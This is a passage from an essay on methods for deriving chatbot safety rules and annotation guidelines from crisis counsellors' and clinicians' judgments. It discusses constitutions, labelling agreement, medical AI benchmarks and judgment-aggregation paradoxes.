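The experts said whether they personally supported each rule before judging what it would achieve. Their support had a weak negative correlation, −0.17 on average, with how useful the rule was for predicting their ratings of replies. When they rated the rule's importance after thinking about its effects on the objectives, the correlation was 0.29. Neither figure is precise because there were so few replies, but these results are not evidence that the rules experts like best are the ones that best capture their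 judgments. A drafting team should therefore ask the counsellors what a rule would do before asking whether they support it.

Konya and colleagues suspect that support was so high because people agree on objectives more easily than on policies. An earlier project with a similar process had produced a mental-health policy with 76 percent support. The objectives are also vaguer, which makes them easier to support. For non-urgent conversations, one objective is that the user "feels validated and reassured", and one of the experts' rules is to highlight the user's positive actions. If a model classified the message about the dog as non-urgent, the objective and the rule could both favour the reply that all twelve counsellors called harmful. Konya and colleagues did not test how accurately the model sorted conversations into the three kinds.

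The division of labour still suits a small expert community. The public could vote on questions outside the counsellors' expertise, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, while the counsellors write the rules.

### Principles drawn from people's reasons

A constitution can also come from judgments that people have already made. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with pairs of replies and people's choices between them. The aim is to find a short list of principles that a language model can use to reproduce as many of those choices as possible. Such a list could match people's choices very well even if nobody had approved of it.

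Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Preferences* that an annotator's choice alone doesn't show why they made it. In one of their examples, a user complains of "a flurk in my glooben", and two replies politely ask for an explanation. The annotator preferred the longer reply because the other seemed a little snarky and dismissive, but a reader might guess that they chose the longer one because it was more detailed.

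Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore uses written reasons for choices as well as general statements about how AI should behave. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best. For principles based on reasons, the score depends on how well they predict the original choices. For general values, it depends on how closely the statements in a group resemble one another.

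The general statements are included because ordinary conversations rarely raise the most serious risks. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5 percent of the reasons people gave for their choices, but in 10.7 percent of their statements about AI in general. Likewise, if none of the counsellors' 300 replies describes a suicide method, a constitution drawn only from their reasons might not forbid describing one.

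Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare a ten-principle grounded constitution, made this way, with one made by the inverse method. About 80 percent preferred the grounded version, both for themselves and for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, and their support for the two sets did not differ significantly. Principles from the inverse method scored slightly higher on fairness. The two results are consistent if people value coverage. The inverse constitution was almost entirely advice on style and clarity, so each principle was unobjectionable, but the set left out honesty and harm. Voting on rules one at a time, as on Polis, can't reveal such an omission.

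The choice of constitution also affected the trained models. The researchers tested the models on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and coded the replies themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of replies from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37 percent from the model trained on the other. They stress that the method produces only candidate constitutions. Its scores don't measure support, because the people who supplied the reasons have never seen the resulting principles. Those people should discuss and ratify the text before anyone uses it.

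### Constitutions that record disagreement

A ratified text can become outdated, or hide the fact that a large minority voted against part of it. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose to revise constitutions regularly and give every provision one of three labels:

- Settled. Discussion has produced wording without serious objections.
- Contested. Disagreement has survived discussion. The constitution includes a main version and one or more minority versions, and records who proposed each and why.
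- Underdetermined. The authors have deliberately left the question open until someone knows the context, for example because laws differ between countries.

They set three conditions for using the contested label, so that people don't use it to avoid hard decisions. The disagreement must persist after informed discussion, it must divide groups and not just individuals, and it must concern values, not facts that evidence could settle. The body that writes the main version should also write the minority versions, since a separate author might write them less well.

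The counsellors' dispute about the man with the clear biopsy result might not meet the last condition. They may disagree about how often such callers are still in danger, which a hotline's records could help to settle. The rule is contested if they agree about the danger but disagree about how intrusive a chatbot may be.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens proposing provisions and a committee of 50 voting on them. Half of the committee were developers, all assumed to be honest. In nearly every run, at least 90 percent of the constitution's provisions were harmless as long as no more than 55 percent of citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. This result depends heavily on the honest developers. When they held at most a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, almost all provisions were typically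 harmful.

The simulation also assumes that every provision is either harmful or not, and that each honest member judges this correctly 85 percent of the time. Real counsellors can all be honest and still disagree systematically about what counts as harm. The labels are a sensible way to record such disagreement, but the simulation doesn't show how well people would use them. A label also doesn't determine what a chatbot does. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could present several views, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a human. Presenting several views on whether to ask about safety would do little to help someone in danger.

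### Which steps work with twenty experts

Anthropic suggests that Collective Constitutional AI can tailor models to specific communities' needs. A panel of twenty crisis counsellors would have to change much of the method, though some steps would become easier.

Proposing and voting work well in a small group. In the American study, each person voted on only a fraction of the statements, and Polis estimates missing votes before it forms groups. If twenty experts propose two statements each, they can all vote on all 40, which gives a complete record of 800 votes. The organisers can also ask whoever wrote an unclear statement what it means instead of deleting it.

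Automatic grouping is much less reliable, because one or two changed votes could move people into different groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that organisers can instead define groups by people's answers to a few chosen statements. The drafting team could group counsellors by whether they would ask everyone about safety, as in the example of eight and four, or by the hotline that trained them. It could also use Blair and colleagues' alternative and compare all 190 pairs of experts. Whichever it chooses, it should publish the votes along with the score. If twenty experts form groups of twelve and eight, a cut-off of 0.723 allows only one dissenter, and the experts need to know what that person objected to.

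The researchers' editing is the easiest part to improve. Asking 1,002 people to approve every merged sentence would have been slow and expensive, but twenty experts can do it in an afternoon. They should see the original statements next to the merged version, and then the exact instruction the model will receive. A counsellor who wrote that the chatbot should "show concern" would notice if those words were missing. The experts should also vote on the complete constitution, since a list of individually popular rules can leave out something essential.

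Before they vote, the experts should see a few replies that each rule would affect, including at least one hard case, as with rules drafted from a discussion. If the counsellors had seen the reply about hotlines before voting on "The chatbot should respect the user's wishes", they would have found their six-to-six split in time to rewrite the rule.

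## Annotation guidelines: definitions precise enough for others to apply

Even if all twelve counsellors vote for a rule, someone who has never worked on a hotline may have to apply it to thousands of replies. Annotation guidelines tell that person, or a model doing the same job, how to label each reply. They aim for agreement in how the rule is applied, so that two readers working separately give the same reply the same label.

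### The guideline cycle

Nobody can foresee every case, so teams usually write guidelines in rounds:

1. Draft. The team writes a definition, with examples of what it covers and what it leaves out.
2. Label. Two or more people apply the draft to the same replies without consulting one another.
3. Measure. The team calculates their agreement, for example as a kappa.
4. Discuss. The labellers go over the replies they disagreed about and explain which sentence each of them relied on.
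5. Rule. Someone with the authority to do so decides the disputed cases, and the team adds the decisions to the guideline.
6. Repeat. The labellers try the new version on fresh replies. Agreement on the old ones would rise anyway, because the guideline now contains the answers.

Suppose the counsellors' draft classes a reply as harmful if it welcomes sudden calm without asking about safety, unless the person gives an ordinary reason for the calm. A student who was desperate about money writes that he has paid back everyone he owed and feels light, and the chatbot congratulates him. One labeller accepts the reply because clearing a debt is an ordinary reason for relief. The other labels the reply harmful because people who have decided to die sometimes settle their affairs first. Both have followed the draft, but the counsellors side with the second labeller, and the team adds a ruling: "Paying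 debts, making a will or saying goodbye is not an ordinary reason."

If the two labellers had settled the question themselves, they would have agreed from then on, but possibly on a rule that the counsellors would reject.

Labellers should also write down which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects don't record this, so nobody can trace a label to the guideline behind it, and proposes making the record part of the method. In the student's case, such a record would have shown at once that both labellers were relying on the words "ordinary reason".

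### Whose judgment the labels record

Low agreement between labellers is a reason to improve the guideline only if they were supposed to agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, labellers give their own views, so disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one view set out in the guideline, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate.

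To show the difference, they had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 had different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. People given the short definition agreed no more than people given no definition. Those with the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their personal views, which suggests that they filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions.

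The counsellors' project needs both kinds of annotation. Their 3,600 verdicts are descriptive, since each counsellor judged the replies by their own expertise. The labels that outsiders produce from the finished guideline are prescriptive. The counsellors should therefore judge the held-out replies before they read the guideline. Otherwise they may apply it instead of using their own judgment, and their agreement with the outsiders would show only that both groups followed the same guideline.

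### Three hundred lines instead of a paragraph

Konstantin Berlin and Adam Swanda of Cisco make the strongest case for long guidelines in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They write a separate set of annotation guidelines, which they call a constitution, for each category of harmful content.

The harassment document is over 300 lines long. A conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or sustained abuse. The reader checks for these in order and stops if one is missing. The rest covers boundaries with neighbouring categories, worked examples, past rulings on edge cases, and how cautious to be when in doubt. Each conversation gets two labels, one for whether the user was trying to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and one for whether harmful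 material appeared. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, only the first label is positive.

Berlin and Swanda tested the documents on about 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category and weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Six models labelled each conversation twice, once from a one-paragraph definition and once from the full document. The table shows how often five of them disagreed with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, about the user's intent, per 1,000 conversations:

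| Model | Harassment: paragraph → full | Non-violent crime: paragraph → full | Hate speech: paragraph → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

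Disagreement fell in every comparison, but the headline 57-fold reduction comes from only one, GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment, where it fell from 22.9 to 0.4. The smallest reduction was about 1.5-fold, for Gemini's labels of hateful content. A long document also helps only readers who can follow it, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest of these models, often reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed them.

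Part of the improvement may come from narrower categories. The full documents exclude much that the paragraphs left open, such as abuse of fictional characters and hostility towards the chatbot. Narrowing a category can reduce disagreement on its own, since annotators would never disagree under a guideline that counted nothing as harassment. Cisco's system flags fewer than 1 percent of conversations as harassment, so we can't tell from the raw disagreement rate whether the boundary became clearer or the category just got smaller. Agreement on the positive cases alone would be more informative, though there were as few as 16 of them for harassment.

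In another test, people and models read the same full documents and labelled 392 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. For non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 requests per 1,000, and three models on 84. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (23 for people, 14 for models) and harassment (43 and 38). Berlin and Swanda argue that the documents are too long for people to keep in mind, so annotators fall back on intuition. They also found that annotators often chose only one category when several applied.

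Disagreement over piracy could explain most of the gap on non-violent crime. The human figure is equivalent to 118 of the 392 requests lacking a unanimous label. About 100 requests resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and only one of the project's four annotators marked these as criminal, although the document explicitly covers piracy. If that annotator was among the three in the comparison, piracy requests make up most of the 118.

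### Disagreement as a sign of a missing ruling

Models can also do the labelling in the guideline cycle. Berlin and Swanda give each document to models from several companies, since models from the same company may agree because of shared assumptions. When the models disagree, an AI agent traces the conflict to a section of the document and drafts a ruling, which a person can accept, change or reject.

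This could save a small community a lot of time. If three models applied the counsellors' guideline to 300 new replies and disagreed about 12, the counsellors could start with those 12, which would probably include the case of the student who paid his debts.

Some conflicts arise even when no rule is missing. After many rounds of revision, the three leading models in the Cisco study still disagreed 191 times. At least 15 of these disagreements did come from a gap in the document, which did not make clear whether a user counts as a target when a chatbot abuses them. In others, two existing rules conflicted, such as a rule about slurs and an exemption for educational material. The models also applied different levels of suspicion to users. An instruction to be highly conservative didn't settle this, since each model interpreted "highly" differently.

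Agreement is less informative than disagreement. Models trained on similar data may fill a gap in the guidelines with the same assumption, so nobody notices the gap. A clear but wrong rule won't produce disagreement either.

### Consistency without fidelity

Suppose the guideline reads, "A reply is harmful only if it describes a method of suicide." Two outsiders could apply this with almost perfect consistency, but both would accept the reply to the woman who gave away her dog, which all twelve counsellors called harmful. More rounds of the guideline cycle wouldn't help, because the outsiders already agree. The mistake can be found only by comparing their answers with the counsellors' own verdicts.

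Berlin and Swanda's first harassment document had a similar problem. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 26 of the harassment requests in HarmBench, or 65 percent. Of these, 17 asked for invented defamatory claims about named politicians and 6 had general targets, as in "bully a child". All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Later revisions, based on disagreements between models, improved fidelity as well as consistency, but the document still missed 48 percent of the harassment requests.

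When annotators' labels conflict with the written guideline, as they did on the piracy requests, someone has to decide which is wrong. Berlin and Swanda treat the labels as errors, which makes sense for a company that sets its own definitions. But if three in four counsellors rejected what a guideline implied, the drafting team would have to consider whether the guideline was wrong.

A written rubric can also change the verdicts while making them more consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had models rate the severity of items in a test of AI-written clinical notes. Without a rubric, agreement between two models from the same family was low (kappa 0.177). With a severity rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662, and both gave more severe ratings than without it. In a check by two clinicians using the rubric, 25 of 32 ratings matched exactly and the rest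 differed by one grade. This suggests clinicians can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show that they would have been as severe without it.

### Asking about features or asking about the rule

The way a team asks its question can also reduce fidelity, even when the guideline names the right features. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each set, the researchers collected judgments of 2,000 images or comments, with 20 people per item in each of two conditions:

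- Features. People said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of them.
- Rule. People read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 38 percent of the meals.

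Small errors can add up when any one feature counts as a violation, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. People also reported 11 of the 12 features more often when asked only about features. Telling them what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could hurt someone.

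The difference carried over into models trained on the feature labels, which flagged too many violations and predicted people's direct verdicts less accurately. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding errors to 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

Rubrics and rule-based rewards rely on the same kind of feature question. A grader might answer separate questions about whether a person was recently desperate, whether they are calm now and whether the chatbot asked about safety. Counsellors who are asked directly whether the reply was harmful could reach a different verdict. They might be stricter, because they see missing someone at risk as the dangerous error. The study's participants were online workers applying invented rules, so it can't show whether experts would be stricter or more lenient. The drafting team can find out by asking experts both kinds of question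 about the same replies.

### OpenAI's guides to sensitive conversations

OpenAI's taxonomies for mental-health conversations have been through much of the guideline cycle. OpenAI tested the retrained model on three topics, using language models to grade some replies against its policies and clinicians to rate others directly:

| Topic | Graded as compliant: earlier GPT-5 → new | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
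|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Compliance improved least on suicide and self-harm, where clinicians saw the largest improvement. This could mean that the written guides miss something clinicians care about, or just that GPT-4o was especially weak on that topic. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often the automated grader and the clinicians agreed on the same replies, which would be a more direct test of how well the guides capture clinicians' judgments. Some disagreement would probably remain however good the guides were, because the clinicians also disagreed with one another.

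OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later revision, in which the company worked with mental-health experts to update its policies and training to cover warning signs that emerge gradually. In tests on long conversations, safe replies improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. The company also introduced short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another, and clinicians advised on when to create them and how long to use them.

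A guideline therefore has to specify how much of the record a labeller should read. The woman who gave away her dog was desperate last week, perhaps in a separate conversation. A labeller who sees only today's message can't apply a rule about people who were recently desperate, however carefully the counsellors worded it.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, gives each conversation its own small guideline. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the model GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets it.

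To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 shared criteria to a large set of replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another, though the physicians disagreed among themselves on 22.5 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model can apply a criterion much as a physician would. But the physicians were judging whether replies had specific features, so the check doesn't show that a reply's total score matches their overall verdict on it.

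The score also depends on who writes the criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how different clinicians' rubrics ranked the same AI outputs. The median correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Without ties, two rubrics with a correlation in that range would put about 69 to 79 percent of pairs of outputs in the same order.

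The choice of grader can matter even more. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gave three leading models the same rubrics and replies to grade. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians' scores 68 percent of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed only about 30 percent of the time. On a set of emergency cases, Claude agreed 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another. A drafting team should therefore test a grader on the team's own cases, since good results on one set may not carry over to another.

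HealthBench is now a poor basis for ranking the leading models because their scores are too close together. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI tests, dropped it after finding that the scores of eight current models had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100. The close scores don't mean HealthBench's criteria are wrong. OpenAI still reported HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

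InclusionMed kept the successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics and reviewed them in several stages. OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions, with unlimited time and web access, and its clinical version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than they did. This may be because the rubrics give points for details a busy doctor would leave out. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which physicians rated replies directly and preferred those of a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to those written by physicians. This makes the rubrics less likely to be the whole explanation.

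The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* had a lower median score on HealthBench Professional for psychiatry (49.4) than for any other named specialty, and individual models ranged from 23.0 to 70.2. The models were also weakest on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. "It should have asked about safety" would be one such criterion. But the benchmark's questions come from clinicians doing their jobs, so even a high score wouldn't show that a model could respond well to the woman who gave away her dog.

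## When members of the community disagree about harm

A guideline needs to have one verdict for each reply, but the counsellors don't always agree on one. For example, they split six to six over the chatbot that agreed to stop mentioning hotlines. The drafting team could break the tie, but it should first find out why the counsellors disagree. Some disagreements disappear when the counsellors look at the reply again or learn one more fact, while others mean that the community has more than one norm.

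### Four reasons for a split

- Error. A counsellor overlooks the line where the chatbot asks about safety, and marks the reply as harmful. She changes her verdict when she sees the reply again, and her slips go in both directions.
- Ambiguity in the case. A user writes, "After Friday I won't be anyone's problem." He could be leaving his job or planning to die. Counsellors who disagree about the chatbot's answer turn out to have understood the message differently, and many say they are unsure.
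- Missing context. A woman asks how many of her sleeping tablets she can safely take, and the chatbot tells her. Her words are clear, but the verdict depends on whether she has been suicidal. The counsellors say "it depends", name the same missing fact and agree once they have it.
- Principled difference. The counsellors who split over the hotlines agree about what the man asked for and what the chatbot did. Six give more weight to his wishes and six to his safety. Both sides are confident, give the same verdicts a month later and divide in the same way over similar replies.

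To check for these causes in order, the team can have the counsellors judge the disputed replies again, then ask them what they think the user meant, and then ask which fact would change their minds. If the counsellors still disagree, the disagreement is probably one of principle. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a similar workflow that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. Organisers add context to the ambiguous cases, and people deliberate about the contested ones to produce new guidelines. Deliberation can fail when context is missing, so the team should supply the facts before calling a meeting.

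Low agreement among experts is not always a fault. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, Lee argues that researchers who treat low agreement as damning for scientific peer review overlook appropriate disagreement. The drafting team therefore can't tell from an agreement figure whether the counsellors need correcting or the community needs more than one rule.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

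In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) investigated why psychiatrists disagree about chatbot replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. Four models answered each message, producing 360 replies. Three psychiatrists calibrated their ratings together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist.

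| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
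| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the researchers' cutoff for poor agreement. Alpha is negative for four factors, but the margin of error excludes zero only for boundaries.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of all three by 0.598 points for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category, but disagreement was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The psychiatrists tended to agree least where a mistake could be most serious, although the gap between suicide and ADHD was only about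 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

The interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists had different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Psychiatrist B cared about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the person's culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot can't know these, C wanted it to say explicitly that it is an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that all three outlooks are legitimate, and that further calibration would produce conformity instead of real agreement.

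The scores for boundaries show the difference most clearly. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, whereas A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their standards differed, and the rubric made the problem worse. It describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly states the chatbot's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither. Asking about the two features separately might have shown that A and C agreed about what the replies contained and disagreed only about whether a disclaimer was necessary.

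The negative alpha for boundaries is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But if one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders.

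The harm scores are harder to reconcile with the researchers' account. The researchers treat C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm, but in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least. C was strict about empathy and disclaimers but lenient about harm. That may be a coherent position, but it isn't the uniformly demanding one that the paper describes. High scores can also lower the ICC, because if the psychiatrists consider nearly all the replies fairly harmless, there are few real differences between replies to detect.

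The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of outlook from personal habit. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so the study can't measure how often they would have contradicted themselves. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have given the kind of plausible but mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson documented. They also saw single replies without any history. B said that raters have to imagine the user and may imagine different people. Disagreement that arises this way is a sign of missing context rather than a difference in principle.

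Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and that seems right, because it shows that trained experts can disagree systematically while using the same rubric. It is still unknown how much of their disagreement was principled, or how common systematic disagreement is among psychiatrists.

### Why raters agreed better in two other studies

Two other studies found much higher agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested the VERA-MH rubric on conversations between chatbots and simulated users, some of whom were suicidal. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria for replies to people with psychosis.

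| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists | 6 psychologists and counsellors or therapists, 3 per conversation | 2 people without clinical training |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns | 64 single replies |
| Rubric | 8 five-point scales | 30 items, leading to a category on each of 5 dimensions | 7 yes-or-no questions |
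| Overall agreement | Alpha 0.147 | Alpha 0.77 | Kappa 0.80 |

The rubrics probably explain much of the difference. VERA-MH classes a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm. Psychiatrists A and C could both have applied that sentence, whether or not they agreed with it. VERA-MH uses what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, while the psychiatrists' rubric left more to their own judgment. VERA-MH's developers had already consulted research, clinical guidelines, outside experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts, so many of the disputes had been settled before the raters received the rubric.

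The two groups of raters also differed. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH and employs the researchers. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace may have inflated agreement. The longer conversations also supplied context that the psychiatrists lacked, though we can't tell from the study how much this helped.

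The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of 450 ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common conflict was between opposite ends of the scale, "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for about 63 of 229 disagreeing pairs. One dangerous feature is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians can give a conversation opposite ratings because they disagree about a single item.

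Reese and colleagues developed their criteria with five clinicians, but the kappa of 0.80 measures agreement between two raters without clinical training. It shows that outsiders can apply the criteria consistently, but not whether clinicians agree with the criteria. One criterion penalizes replies that challenge or question a delusion. Yet the paper cites guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. A clinician might therefore approve of a reply that gently offers another explanation even if the criterion penalizes it, and the kappa does not measure this kind of disagreement.

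A precisely worded rule can also settle a dispute over principle in favour of one side. All twelve counsellors could apply the rule "The chatbot must stop mentioning hotlines when asked" in the same way, even if six of them thought it was wrong.

### When majorities contradict each other

Experts can also accept the same rule, apply it without any mistake in logic, and still produce a contradiction as a group. Suppose the rule is that a reply is harmful if it gives details of a suicide method and the user shows signs of risk. Three counsellors judge one reply:

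| | Gives method detail? | User shows risk? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counsellor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Counsellor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, two of the three members say it is met, so the reply is harmful under the rule. But two of the three find the reply acceptable. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from that literature in which judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on each condition, but not if it votes on the outcome.

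When a decision depends on more conditions, a group can reject it unanimously even though a majority accepts each condition. List and Pettit describe three workers who vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can manage without the extra pay. Two of the three workers accept each condition, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three vote against the purchase.

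This matters for any rubric that breaks a verdict into features. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people report more violations when asked about features than when asked about the rule. The paradox can arise without that difference, even if every counsellor's answers to the two kinds of question are perfectly consistent. A team that trained one grader on majority answers about the conditions and another on majority verdicts would produce graders that give conflicting results on this reply.

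Voting on conditions is sometimes the less cautious method. If the rule were "method detail or signs of risk", one counsellor might see only method detail, another only signs of risk, and a third neither. A majority would then reject each condition, even though two of the three counsellors would call the reply harmful.

List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No method of combining judgments can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, including everything that follows from them, if it meets three requirements:

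- It accepts any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It treats all members equally.
- It decides every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theorem as the first of many such results. In practice, a group has to give up one of the requirements or accept an occasional contradiction.

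Dropping the first requirement means relying on members' views to converge, though they needn't agree fully. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers are consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. For example, if a strict counsellor sees both method detail and risk, a middle one sees only risk and a lenient one sees neither, the majority's answers match the middle counsellor's. The contradiction also can't arise when more than 75 percent of members affirm each of two conditions, because more than half must then affirm both. On a panel of twelve, this takes at least ten votes for each condition.

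If the team drops the requirement of equality, a supervisor can decide the contradictory cases. If it drops the third requirement instead, it can give some questions priority over others. It could vote on the conditions and derive the verdict from them, which keeps the reasoning consistent, or it could follow the vote on the verdict and treat the conditions as evidence.

If the specification is meant to reproduce the counsellors' verdicts, the team should usually start with the verdicts and then look at what divided the counsellors. Here all three accept the rule, but one doubts that the reply is detailed enough for it to apply, and another doubts that the user is at risk. Clearer definitions of "detail" and "risk" might resolve the disagreement without a new rule.

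### Averages, votes and separate rules

Averaging cancels out random errors in opposite directions, but it works badly for differences in principle. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the mean is 3. In that rubric, a 3 describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks the reply fits that description.

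A majority vote at least produces a verdict that some members hold, but it gives a seven-to-five split the same label as a unanimous decision. If the same five people lose every time, the specification contains only the majority's outlook. Jafari and colleagues therefore call aggregation a policy choice. Strict rules about boundaries may discourage overreliance on a chatbot but drive away people who have no other support, while looser rules may confuse users about what the chatbot is.

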